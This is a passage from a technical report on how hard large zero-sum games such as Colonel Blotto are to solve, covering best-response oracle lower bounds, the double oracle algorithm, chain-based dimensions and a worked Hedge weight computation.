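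The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. A formula with 42 variables has 4.4 trillion assignments, about as many as there are allocations in Blotto with 100 troops. The search needs only one satisfying assignment, so a computer that tests a billion a second finishes in at most about 73 minutes. In Blotto, no single allocation is a good strategy, and the straightforward methods would run for years. Completeness describes how running times grow as the programs get longer, so it can't rank two games of a given size by difficulty.

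Completeness also concerns the worst case within a family of games. Many formulas with thousands of variables are easy to satisfy, and games built from them are easy to solve. The completeness results therefore give no reason to expect a program to fail at a particular huge game, and its success there would not be evidence against them.

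## Does being able to compute best responses remove the dependence on size?

Every algorithm that looks up single entries fails on the hidden-row game, but one call to a best-response oracle solves it, because the hidden row is the best response to any column. Hazan and Koren determined how much such an oracle helps in general. In their model, a payoff look-up or an oracle call takes one step, but the running time also counts every action the algorithm writes on the list it hands to an oracle. The running time is therefore at least the number of different actions the algorithm names.

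A best-response oracle reduces the dependence on the number of actions from N to √N. Up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm with the oracle can find an ε-equilibrium in time √N/ε², compared with N/ε² without it, and no algorithm takes less than √N time in every game, even with the oracle. With 4.3 trillion actions, √N is about 2.1 million. A quantum computer that looks up one payoff at a time achieves the same speedup, and in both cases the time is still exponential in the length of an action's name.

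### Competing with past leaders

Call an action the leader after a given round if it is a best response to the opponent's frequencies so far. One oracle call per round identifies it. Fictitious play, which always plays the latest leader, can incur regret every time the lead changes. Hazan and Koren's subroutine, LEADERS, has total regret of order √(LT) after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of different leaders. If the same two actions swap the lead a thousand times and no other action ever leads, L is 2.

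LEADERS uses a variant of Hedge that does less computation per round. Ordinary Hedge on k actions reads k payoffs per round. The variant picks one of the k actions at random, reads its payoff, multiplies it by k so that the estimate is right on average, and updates only that action's weight. The noise in these estimates raises the regret from about √T to about √(kT). The variant therefore needs k times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy, but each round takes almost no time.

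The actions that will lead aren't known in advance, so LEADERS keeps a buffer of the k most recent leaders. A new leader replaces the action that has gone longest without leading and inherits its weight. The right buffer size and learning rate depend on how the game unfolds, so LEADERS runs copies of this procedure with many combinations of the two and uses another copy of Hedge to choose among them.

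The proof divides the game into epochs. An epoch ends once every action that had led by the epoch's first round has led for the last time. Call the action that leads at the end of an epoch its final leader. Between the final leader's first and last leads, the only other actions that lead are ones whose last lead falls in that epoch or a neighboring one. A large enough buffer therefore holds the final leader for the whole epoch. A player who used each epoch's final leader throughout that epoch would do at least as well as one who played the best single action for the whole game, so it is enough for LEADERS to have low regret within each epoch.

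### Adding random guesses

The number of leaders can be far larger than √N, so Hazan and Koren draw about 2√N ln T actions at random. With probability at least 1 − 1/√T, the sample contains one of the top √N actions when all actions are ranked by the last round in which they lead. Let T₀ be the last round in which this sampled action leads.

Up to round T₀, no action has done better than this sampled action, so the fast form of Hedge on the random sample has low regret. After round T₀, at most √N different actions ever lead, so LEADERS has low regret. Because T₀ is unknown, a top-level Hedge chooses between the two. The average regret is then at most 40·N^(1/4)·ln(NT)/√T, which falls to ε after about √N/ε² rounds.

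In a game, the opponent reacts to a player's earlier choices, which the basic regret bound doesn't allow for. Hazan and Koren solve this by drawing one action to play and separate ones to update the weights. The actions a player has played then affect their later choices only through the opponent's moves.

### The bill for Colonel Blotto

With its constants, the theorem guarantees an ε-equilibrium with probability 1 − δ after

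T = 240² · (√N/ε²) · ln²(240N/(εδ))

rounds. In Blotto with 100 troops and 10 fields, √N/ε² is about 800 million for ε = 0.05. The constant and the squared logarithm multiply this by almost 100 million, and for δ = 0.05 the result is about 8 × 10¹⁶ rounds. Plain Hedge needs about as many weight updates per player, but a round isn't a single step. In this game LEADERS runs 21 buffer sizes with 57 time scales each, so each player updates about 1,200 weights per round.

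| Troops, fields | Actions per player | Hedge: weight updates per player | Hazan–Koren: rounds | Hazan–Koren: weight updates per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10 | about 4.3 trillion | 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 200, 20 | about 10²⁷ | 5 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

At a billion updates a second, one player's share of the updates in the smaller game would take about 3,000 years, compared with three years for Hedge. The algorithm's guarantee is better than Hedge's only above roughly 10¹⁹ actions per player. In the larger game it needs about 3,000 times fewer updates than Hedge, but they would still take more than 400 years at a billion billion per second. These figures use constants from a worst-case proof, so an actual run could finish much sooner.

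The algorithm does save memory. In the smaller game, each player's weights fit in several gigabytes, compared with 34 terabytes for Hedge. But the list of the opponent's past actions, which the algorithm passes to the oracle every round, can grow much longer than that.

### A maximum that is hard to find

The proof that √N is necessary starts from a search problem. Each of N = 2^d items has a d-bit string as its label, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The strings are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each corner has a whole number, and only one corner, the top, has no neighbour with a higher number. Moving repeatedly to a neighbour with a higher number always leads to the top, but the path can be very long.

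Aldous (1983), in *Minimization Algorithms and Random Walk on the d-Cube*, proved that even a randomized algorithm may have to evaluate the function about 2^(d/2) times to find its maximum. (He looked for a minimum, which only reverses the signs.) Aaronson, in *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments*, simplified the argument and improved the bound to order 2^(d/2)/d².

In Aaronson's construction, the function rises along a path that starts at a known corner and runs for 2^(d/2)/100 steps. The path cycles through the d bits in order and flips each with probability 1/2, so after any d steps it has reached a uniformly random corner. Off the path, the function falls with distance from the start, so there is no second peak. An algorithm can follow the path one step at a time, which takes about as many steps as the path is long. It can also evaluate random corners to try to land further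 along, but each has at most a 2^(−d/2)/100 chance of being on the path. Finding a corner on the path doesn't help the algorithm predict where the path will be d steps later.

A simple algorithm comes close to these lower bounds. It evaluates √(Nd) random corners, then climbs from the highest. On average only about √(N/d) corners are higher than its starting point, so the climb takes at most that many steps, each requiring d evaluations. For d = 42, which gives 4.4 trillion corners, √(Nd) is about 14 million. Zhang's *(Almost) tight bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search* proved that no randomised algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. A deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 2^d/√d evaluations, or about 700 billion. Hazan and Koren's algorithm has the same two stages. It samples about √N actions, then follows the leaders that come after the best of them.

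### A game that hides the maximum

Hazan and Koren use a version of the problem in which the algorithm only has to determine whether the top value is even or odd. One way to hide the answer is to double every value and then add 0 or 1 to the top one, so that all the other values are even whatever the answer is.

They turn the function into a game in which each player names a corner. The row player earns 1 if his corner is higher than hers and 0 otherwise, except when both name the top. In that case he earns 1/4 if the top value is even and 3/4 if it is odd. With d = 2 and values 0 for corner 10, 1 for 00, 2 for 01 and 3 for 11, the payoff matrix is this:

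| | 10 | 00 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Naming the top is at least as good as any other action, whatever the opponent does, so it is an equilibrium for both players to name the top. The value of the game is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on whether the top is even or odd. Anyone who knows the value to within less than 1/4 therefore knows whether the top is even or odd.

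To answer a best-response query, return the highest corner among those on the list and their neighbours. If the list contains the top, this rule returns the top, which is always a best response. If it doesn't, the highest corner on the list has a higher neighbour, so the rule returns a corner higher than every corner on the list. That corner wins against all of them, which is the best any action can do. In the small example, the rule answers a list containing only 00 with 01, and a list containing 00 and 01 with 11.

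An algorithm that names s corners during its run learns the function only at those corners and their neighbours, which is at most s(d + 1) corners. If it finds the value of the game, it has solved the search problem, so s(d + 1) must be at least of order 2^(d/2)/d². The algorithm must therefore name at least on the order of √N/log³N actions.

This bound shows how the amount of computation grows, but it is weak for games of moderate size. For N = 2⁴², √N/log³N is only 28 before constants. For a single player facing a fixed sequence of opposing moves, Hazan and Koren proved a sharper bound of √N/4, which is about half a million actions in Blotto with 100 troops. They divide the actions into √N blocks of √N each and hide one good action in each block. The player loses 1 in every round unless both sides play good actions and the player's is from the same block as the opponent's or a later one.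 The opponent plays the good actions block by block.

The good action in the last block never loses, but the player doesn't know which action that is. If he asks the oracle for a best response to his opponent's past moves, it can return her latest good action, which her next move makes worthless. To avoid this, he has to find a good action among √N candidates in a later block.

### Which methods the bound covers

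The theorem applies to every algorithm that learns about the payoffs only through entries and best responses, including fictitious play. In the hard game, if fictitious play starts below the top, each best response moves the players one step up the cube. Until one of them plays the top, each could gain everything by switching to it, so the duality gap stays at 1, the largest possible. Once both have played the top, the gap equals the share of rounds they spent on other strategies. Reaching a gap of 0.05 therefore takes about 20 times as many rounds in total as the climb took.

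The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that naming actions counts as computation. Otherwise, the algorithm could pass the oracle a mixture over all N corners and find the top in a single call.

The other is that the oracle may return any best response when there are several. In the hard game there are usually many, and the top is always one of them, so an oracle that picked it would end the search at once. The theorem therefore limits what an algorithm can guarantee with an arbitrary valid oracle. A program that computes best responses for a particular game may break ties much more helpfully.

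### Why random examples are easier

In machine learning, an optimisation oracle is usually called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It takes a list of labelled examples and returns the rule that makes the fewest errors on them. In statistical learning, the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and about log N of them are enough to choose a good rule among N.

The same is true in a game if the opponent's mixed strategy never changes. Suppose the row player can sample actions from that strategy but can't see its probabilities. He draws m actions and asks the oracle for the best response to the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, if m = 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε², the average payoffs of all N of his actions against the sample are within ε/2 of their true payoffs with probability at least 1 − δ. The action the oracle returns is then within ε of the best. With 4.3 trillion actions and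 ε = δ = 0.05, about 26,000 draws and one oracle call are enough.

In online learning, the opponent chooses each example after seeing what the learner has done, or plans the whole sequence to be as hard as possible. With the same oracle, the running time rises from log N to √N, an exponential gap. This surprised Hazan and Koren because much earlier work suggested that problems solvable efficiently offline are also solvable efficiently online. They also proved the √N bound for online binary classification, where the opponent picks an example and its yes-or-no label.

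*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies opponents between these two extremes. In each round the opponent must draw the example from a distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed distribution known to the learner. With σ = 1 the examples are independent draws, and as σ shrinks the opponent has more freedom. Without limits on computation, the number of rounds a learner needs grows only with log(1/σ). But a learner that finds its rules with an ERM oracle and must commit to one before seeing each example needs time of order at least 1/√σ, up to logarithmic factors. If there are N possible examples and the fixed distribution is uniform, σ = 1/N lets the opponent pick any example with certainty, and the bound is again √N.

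The gap closes if the opponent controls only part of each example. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) studies the case where inputs are drawn at random from an unknown distribution and the opponent sets each round's losses after seeing the input and the history. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the record of past losses and makes one oracle call per round. Its regret is of order √(T log N), up to logarithmic factors in T, so it matches Hedge without listing the N rules. The learner doesn't need to draw extra inputs from the distribution.

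### Counting oracle calls alone

Hazan and Koren's lower bound is on total running time, which leaves open whether an algorithm with unlimited computation could do well with few best-response calls. Several results from 2025 and 2026 address this question for classification. They use the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner knows all the candidate rules and one of them is always right.

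Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami proved in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) that a learner who sees the rules only through an ERM oracle can be forced to make on the order of 2^D mistakes, where D is the Littlestone dimension. For D = 20, that is about a million instead of 20. The bound holds for any finite number of calls, even with unlimited computation between them. Their *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) shows that if a learner makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q much smaller than √T, its regret is at least of order T/Q, even for classes with D = 1. With a fixed number of calls, the average regret therefore stays above a positive constant however large T is.

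*The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives the learner much more. The learner knows all T inputs in advance, but not their labels. Given any weights on the inputs, the oracle finds the rule whose labels have the largest weighted sum and returns all T of that rule's labels. One of the N rules is always right, so a learner who could list the rules would make at most log₂ N mistakes by predicting with the majority of the rules consistent with the labels seen so far.

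Wu proved that, for classes with log₂ N = T^β and any fixed β between 0 and 1, no learner whose number of oracle calls is polynomial in T can guarantee fewer than order √(T log N) mistakes. With T = 10,000 and N = 2¹⁰⁰, log₂ N is 100 and √(T log₂ N) is 1,000, ignoring constants. An earlier algorithm achieves the √(T log N) rate with two calls per round, so for these classes, knowing that one rule is always right doesn't improve the rate achievable with polynomially many calls.

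Wu's proof splits the rounds into two phases. The true rules that matter in the second phase appear only in combination with the correct labels of the first. Wu spreads these rules at random over a larger set of inputs and adds a fixed set of decoy rules. For almost any weighting the learner can choose before the first phase ends, some decoy scores at least as well as every true rule, so the learner gets no information about the second phase from the answer. Repeating the construction adds up the learner's mistakes across phases.

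This result removes both assumptions behind Hazan and Koren's bound. Wu counts only oracle calls, not the naming of actions, and the oracle breaks ties by a fixed alphabetical rule that the learner knows. The result also shows how much the hidden inputs matter in Hazan and Koren's setting. If the learner knows the inputs, two calls per round give regret that depends on N only through log N, even if no rule is right.

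### What a structured game would lack

The hard game contains a chain of about √N actions, each beating all the earlier ones, and the oracle returns them one at a time. Methods that start with a small subgame and keep adding best responses would have to work through the whole chain. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) shows that best responses alone lead to an approximate equilibrium, even if the players have infinitely many actions, when the game satisfies a dimension condition that excludes such chains.

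Action names are also uninformative in the hard game. Flipping one bit of a name can change the action's payoff from 0 to 1, and the change gives no information about where the top is. In Blotto with 10 fields, moving one troop from one field to another changes the payoff by at most 1/20, and the change depends only on how many troops the opponent has on those two fields.

A game can still be hard when similar strategies have similar payoffs. Hazan and Koren extend the hard problem from the corners of the cube to all its points, with payoffs that change no faster than the distance between points. An algorithm with an optimisation oracle still needs time exponential in d to bring the average regret below order 1/√d. Efficient algorithms do exist for convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global one. They also exist when losses are linear in a short list of features, because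 the algorithm can add random noise to the feature totals before each oracle call. Blotto payoffs have this form because they are sums over the fields.

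## When does it work to start with a few actions and add best responses?

In many large games, players need only a few of their actions to play optimally. In the smallest Blotto game, an optimal strategy uses three of the 15 allocations, and a player who knew which three could compute the strategy from a table with nine entries. The double oracle algorithm builds such a table step by step, using best-response oracles to find the missing actions. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003 in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, where they looked for paths on which a robot could cross a room unseen.

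### Solving a small table and enlarging it

Each player starts with a list that contains one arbitrary action. A round has three steps:

1. Solve the subgame in which both players may use only the actions on their lists, for example by linear programming.
2. Call each player's oracle for a best response, among all N actions, to the opponent's strategy in that solution.
3. Stop if the duality gap is at most ε. Otherwise, add the two best responses to the lists.

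Fictitious play responds to the average of the opponent's past actions, whereas the double oracle algorithm responds to an equilibrium of the subgame.

A common variant of rock-paper-scissors adds a well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
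| Well | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Both players start with paper and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, well. The game is symmetric, so their lists stay identical to each other.

| Round | Actions on the list | Solution of the subgame | Best response and its payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Paper | Scissors, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper, scissors | Scissors | Rock, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Paper, scissors, rock | 1/3 each | Well, 2/3 | 1/3 |
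| 4 | All four | Paper, scissors and well, 1/3 each | All three earn 1/2 | 0 |

In round 2, rock and the well are equally good against scissors. If the oracle had returned the well, the algorithm would have finished in round 3 without adding rock.

The algorithm ends after at most 2N − 1 rounds, because every round before the last adds at least one action to the lists. If a round adds none, both best responses are already listed. The current strategies are an equilibrium of the subgame, so neither player can gain by switching to a listed action. The best responses therefore gain nothing, and the gap is zero.

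The stopping test is a valid certificate because the two best responses give the gap in the full game. Their payoffs also bound the game's value from above and below. Bounds from earlier rounds remain valid, so the algorithm can keep the tightest ones.

This argument gives no better limit than the number of actions, and some games reach that limit. Suppose one player writes down k bits and the other tries to guess them, which is the identity-matrix game again. An exact solution requires adding all 2ᵏ strings, but an approximate one takes far fewer rounds. The writer adds a string that the guesser hasn't listed, the guesser copies it in the next round, and once both have t strings the gap is 1/t. About 40 rounds give a gap of 0.05 for any k.

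### The robot and the sensors

In the game that McMahan and colleagues studied, a robot picks a path through a mapped room and an adversary secretly places a sensor. The robot is penalized for the distance it travels and for each cell where the sensor sees it. A mixture of sensor placements gives each cell an average penalty, so Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm computes the robot's best response. The program finds the adversary's best response by checking every placement.

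With 32 possible placements, the algorithm took 15 rounds on a grid of 54 by 45 cells, 14 on one of 135 by 113 and 15 on one of 269 by 226. The number of rounds barely changed even though the larger grids have vastly more paths. This is partly because a player always has an optimal strategy that uses no more actions than the opponent has, so 32 paths are enough for the robot on any grid. With 328 placements on the smallest grid, the algorithm needed 47 rounds.

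It was also faster than solving the whole game as a linear program. On the smallest grid, with 32 placements, it took 1.9 seconds and the linear program took 56.8. On the middle grid, with 92 placements, it took 18 seconds and the linear program took almost two and a half hours, although the linear-programming software was short of memory there.

### Games that take exponentially many rounds

Starting with a few actions and adding best responses typically takes tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even for games far too large to list, according to Zhang and Sandholm (2024) in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. They prove that so few rounds are not guaranteed, even for games with short descriptions and very simple equilibria.

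Their main example is a game in which each player names a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 from the lower, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. For n = 4 the row player's payoffs are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players name the highest number. If both start with 0, the best response is 1, because it earns the bonus. Both players then choose 1 in the subgame with 0 and 1, and the best response to that is 2. The players climb one number per round, and the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, stays at 1 until they reach the top. If the two starting numbers are random, the higher one is on average two thirds of the way up. The highest number in play rises by at most one per round, so the algorithm needs at least about n/3 rounds on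 average.

This lower bound is exponential in the length of the program needed to run the game, because a short program can run it when n = 2ᵏ. Zhang and Sandholm write the game as a stochastic game, in which both players choose at the same time in each state, and their choices (and sometimes chance) determine the next state. Each player gives their number one bit at a time, starting with the most significant. The state records whether the numbers are equal so far, one is ahead but may still end up exactly one higher, or one is certain to end up more than one higher. This takes at most five states per bit. The players can't see the state, so a strategy is a string of bits. With 42 bits, about 200 states define a game with 4.4 trillion actions per player, on which the double oracle algorithm takes on average at least 1.5 trillion rounds.

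Tie-breaking doesn't matter in this game, because every subgame has a unique solution and every best response is unique. It matters a great deal without the bonus, because every higher number is then a best response. If the oracle returned the highest number, the algorithm would finish almost immediately. If it picked at random among the best responses, the algorithm would need about 30 rounds or fewer on average for 42 bits, because each pick skips about half of the remaining numbers. The algorithm takes on the order of 2ᵏ rounds only if the oracle always returns the next number. The game without the bonus is very easy for other methods. The first bit on which the players differ decides the winner, so the players can see the state, and backward induction solves the game as a series of 42 two-by-two games.

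The last zero-sum example is a game tree, in which every position can be reached in only one way. Chance picks one of k small games, each player chooses 0 or 1, and the game ends. In the first small game, the row player wins if the choices match. In the others, the row player loses only by choosing 0 when the column player chooses 1. The row player starts with the strategy "always 1" and the column player with "always 0". The algorithm can then take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, but only if an adversary chooses the starting strategies, the solution of every subgame and every best response.

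The adversary repeatedly gives the column player a new string that is no better for her than her current one. In the same round, the row player's oracle answers with a copy of her current string, which beats that string in all k games but doesn't beat her new one. The subgame's solution can then return to "always 1" against her new string. The gap stays at 1/k on a scale from 0 to 1. For k = 42 that is 0.024, so the starting pair is already a 0.05-equilibrium and the algorithm would stop in the first round at that accuracy.

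| Game | Choices left to an adversary | When the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing k bits | None | Exact equilibrium only |
| Higher number wins, with bonus | None, random start | Constant gap |
| Higher number wins, no bonus | Best responses | Constant gap |
| Game tree with k small games | Start, subgame solutions, best responses | Gap below 1/k |

Zhang and Sandholm also discuss adding a best response only if it gains at least some fixed amount. This removes the slowness in the game tree, where her new strings gain nothing, but not in the other games. They give another game tree that takes exponentially many rounds, in which the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. Two variants designed for game trees, sequence-form double oracle and extensive-form double oracle, need at most polynomially many rounds in the size of the tree.

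The bonus game is much easier for a method that also samples actions at random, as Hazan and Koren's does. If the method draws 2.1 million random numbers below 2⁴² and climbs from the highest, it reaches the top in only about 2.1 million rounds on average.

### Measuring the chains in a game

The slow games with a constant gap are chains, in which each action beats all the earlier ones. A way to measure the longest chain in a game would help to predict whether best responses can lead the players along such a chain.

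The threshold dimension of a payoff matrix with entries 0 and 1 is the largest m for which we can pick m rows and m columns, in some order, so that row i earns 1 against column j if i ≤ j and 0 if i > j. The ones in the picked entries then form a triangle. In the number game without the bonus, this dimension is about n. In an identity matrix of any size it is 1, because m = 2 would need a row with two ones.

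The Littlestone dimension, introduced in the last section, is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner. For a matrix, the learner predicts the entries of an unknown row. The opponent names one column at a time and may declare any prediction wrong, as long as at least one row still fits all the answers. The identity matrix has dimension 1, because a learner who always predicts 0 identifies the row after one mistake. A triangle with eight rows has dimension 3, because the opponent can always name a column that splits the remaining rows in half, so half of them still fit after each mistake.

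If one of the two dimensions is finite, so is the other. A chain of length m implies a Littlestone dimension of at least about log₂ m, and a Littlestone dimension of D implies a chain of length at least about log₂ D. A matrix with N rows has Littlestone dimension at most log₂ N, and a matrix of dimension 42 can contain a chain of 4.4 trillion actions.

When payoffs can be any numbers, high and low entries must differ by a margin. The fat-threshold dimension at margin ε is the length of the longest chain in which, for some number θ, all the high entries are at least θ + ε and all the low ones are at most θ. Suppose each player names a real number between 0 and 1. If the higher number wins everything, there are chains of any length. If the row player earns (1 + x − y)/2, where x is the row player's number and y is the column player's, x must change by at least 2ε between consecutive actions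 in a chain. With ε = 0.05, no chain is longer than 11, although both players have infinitely many actions.

The matrix behind Hazan and Koren's √N lower bound, in which the higher corner of a cube wins, has a large threshold dimension. If we pick one corner for each value of the height function, we get a chain of actions whose payoffs form a triangle. The hard functions must take many values, because a climb from corner to corner rises by at least one value per step. With few values, it would reach the top quickly and contradict Aldous's lower bound. In Aaronson's construction, the chain is as long as the rising path, about 21,000 actions for 4.4 trillion corners. The chain grows like √N, so a family of games with a fixed bound on the fat-threshold dimension can't contain these matrices.

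### Infinite games and the value

Chains also determine whether some infinite games have a value. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whoever commits to a mixed strategy first loses almost every time, because any mixed strategy puts nearly all its probability below some number, and the opponent can name that number. The game therefore has no value, and von Neumann's minimax theorem does not extend to it.

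Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) proved in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* that, for games with payoffs 0 and 1 and finite VC dimension, the minimax theorem holds in the game and all its subgames if and only if the matrix contains no infinite triangle. The VC dimension is the largest number d of columns on which the rows show all 2ᵈ patterns of zeros and ones. A triangle of any size has VC dimension 1, so a finite VC dimension does not rule out infinite triangles. In particular, every 0/1 game with finite Littlestone dimension has a value, and the players can get arbitrarily close to it with strategies that use finitely many actions.

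The players may not be able to attain the game's value. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, Alice picks a whole number and Bob wins if he guesses it. If Alice picks uniformly at random from the first n numbers, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/n, so the game's value to her is 1. But any distribution over the whole numbers gives some number positive probability, and Bob can guess that number, so no strategy wins with certainty. The double oracle algorithm would never find an exact solution, but it would reach a gap of 0.05 in about 40 rounds, as in the game with k bits.

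### A bound on the rounds that doesn't depend on N

Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, proved a guarantee under this condition for a variant of the double oracle algorithm. The players take turns. The column player first finds a near-optimal strategy for the game in which she may use any action and the row player only those on his list. She adds all the actions in that strategy's support to her list. The row player then does the same against her new list. Each turn needs only best responses for the unrestricted player, because the restricted player can run Hedge on a short list. The algorithm stops when a turn changes the subgame's value by at most ε, and then neither player can gain more than 5ε by deviating.

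The proof shows that a long run of the algorithm would build a long chain. Suppose the algorithm runs for T rounds. In each round, the column player's turn lowers the value by more than ε, and the row player's turn then raises it by more than ε. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ε/2. One of these intervals contains the value after the column player's turn in at least about εT/2 rounds. Let θ be the upper end of that interval. In each of these rounds, the row player's turn then raises the value to at least θ + ε/2.

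Because the lists only grow, a strategy she found in one of these rounds holds every strategy from his earlier lists to at most θ, while his lists from that round on contain a strategy that earns him at least θ + ε/2 against it. The players' near-optimal strategies from these rounds therefore form a chain, and T can't be much more than the length of the longest chain of mixed strategies divided by ε.

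The condition is about chains of single actions, but the rounds produce chains of mixed strategies. To connect the two, Assos and colleagues use a method from Hanneke and colleagues. They replace each mixed strategy with a short list of actions, as in the small-support theorem. For any two rounds, at least one pair of positions in these lists must show a clear difference between the high and the low payoff. They colour the link between the two rounds according to that pair of positions and the level of the payoffs. By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough collection of rounds contains a large group whose links all have the same colour. If that colour stands for position 3 in his lists and position 8 in hers, the third and eighth actions from those rounds form a chain of single actions. The collection may have to be exponentially larger than the group, so the chain of mixed strategies can still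 be very long when every chain of single actions is short.

The number of best-response calls is at most the smaller of two quantities, up to a constant factor:

e^(C·S/ε²) and (1/ε)^(C·I²·F/ε⁵).

Here F is the fat-threshold dimension, S is a version of the Littlestone dimension for payoffs between 0 and 1, both at a margin proportional to ε, and C is a constant. I is the analogue of the VC dimension and measures how richly the payoffs vary at all margins. Neither bound contains N, so both apply even to infinite games, but they are enormous. With ε = 0.05, C = 1 and S = 1, the first is e⁴⁰⁰, about 10¹⁷⁴. If C·I²·F = 1, the second is 20 to the power 3.2 million, a number with more than four million digits. For every finite game in this report, the trivial limit of 2N − 1 rounds is far smaller.

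In Blotto the dimension itself is large. With 100 troops and 10 fields, suppose the row player puts x troops on field 1 and the rest on field 2, while the column player puts y troops on field 1 and the rest on field 3, with x and y between 0 and 99. The row player wins field 2, the column player wins field 3, and they tie on the seven empty fields. The row player's payoff is at least 0.5 if x ≥ y, and 0.45 otherwise. This is a chain of length 100 with a margin of 0.05, so F is at least 100 in the bound above. The chain is still tiny compared with the 4.3 trillion allocations, and the algorithm need not follow it. The theorem explains why the double oracle algorithm can work in infinite games, but it doesn't predict the few dozen rounds the algorithm took for the robot.

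Part of the exponential growth can't be avoided. Assos and colleagues apply the same idea to online classification. The learner keeps a pool of rules, runs Hedge on the pool and, after enough mistakes, adds a rule that fits all the examples so far. If one rule is always right and the learner may predict with a weighted majority of the pool, it makes at most on the order of 4ᵐ mistakes, where m is the threshold dimension. A second bound is exponential in the Littlestone dimension D. Two years later, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami proved that any learner relying on an oracle to find rules that fit the examples can be forced to make at least on the order of 2ᴰ mistakes.

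### Opponents who must spread their play

Long chains are less of a problem when the opponent can't choose points precisely. Suppose an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1 separates points labelled 0 from points labelled 1. An unrestricted opponent can always choose the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the cutoff and declare the learner's prediction wrong. The learner then makes a mistake in every round, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

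The smoothed setting of Block and colleagues, described in the last section, prevents the opponent from placing points this precisely. If the reference distribution that limits the opponent is uniform and σ = 0.01, an interval of width w receives a probability of at most 100w. After 14 halvings, the interval that contains the cutoff is narrower than 0.0001, so a point falls inside it with probability less than 1%, and the opponent can no longer continue the binary search.

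The VC dimension d then determines how hard the problem is. Block and colleagues give a learner that adds random noise to the past examples and makes one oracle call per round. It reaches an average regret of ε in about d/(σε²) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 1, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 rounds. The total running time is longer because the learner must also write out the noisy examples it passes to the oracle. It grows as d²/(σ^(5/2)ε⁴), or about 16 billion steps in the example. Neither figure depends on the number of rules.

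For a game with N actions per player, a uniform reference distribution prevents the opponent from giving any action a probability above 1/(σN), so she must use at least σN actions. An equilibrium under this limit can be far from equilibrium in the original game. In the number game without the bonus, two players who must each spread their play over at least 1% of the numbers would mix evenly over the highest 1%. Without the limit, either player could name the top number and win almost every time, so this pair has a duality gap of nearly 1 in the original game. The opponent's best response also becomes harder to compute, because it is now an even mixture over the σN columns that are best for her, and a best-response oracle returns only one of them.

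## What if payoffs add up over parts of an action?

The general methods treat each action as a label with no internal structure. A Blotto allocation over 10 fields is a list of ten numbers, and its payoff is the sum of the payoffs on each field. Hedge can therefore draw from its distribution over 4.3 trillion allocations without listing them.

Let G_f(j) be what j troops on field f would have earned over all rounds so far. An allocation's total is the sum of these numbers over the fields, and an exponential turns a sum into a product. Beaglehole and colleagues use this to write the Hedge weight of an allocation x as

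e^(ηG(x)) = w₁(x₁) · w₂(x₂) · … · w_k(x_k), where w_f(j) = e^(ηG_f(j)).

With 100 troops and 10 fields, there are 10 × 101 = 1,010 factors, and they determine all 4.3 trillion weights.

### A draw by hand

In an example with 4 troops and 3 fields, the opponent plays (2, 2, 0) in the first round. With η = 6 ln 2, each tied field multiplies an allocation's weight by 2 and each won field multiplies it by 4. A real run would use a much smaller η, but this value makes the weights whole numbers.

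To add up the weights of all 15 allocations, let S_h(m) be the total weight of all ways to place exactly m troops on the first h fields. If field h gets j of them, the other m − j go to the earlier fields, so

S_h(m) = Σⱼ w_h(j) · S_{h−1}(m − j), with j running from 0 to m.

| Troops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| w₃ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| S₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
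| S₂ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

The entry 5, for example, is 1·2 + 1·1 + 2·1. The total for all three fields is

S₃(4) = 2·20 + 4·12 + 4·5 + 4·2 + 4·1 = 120.

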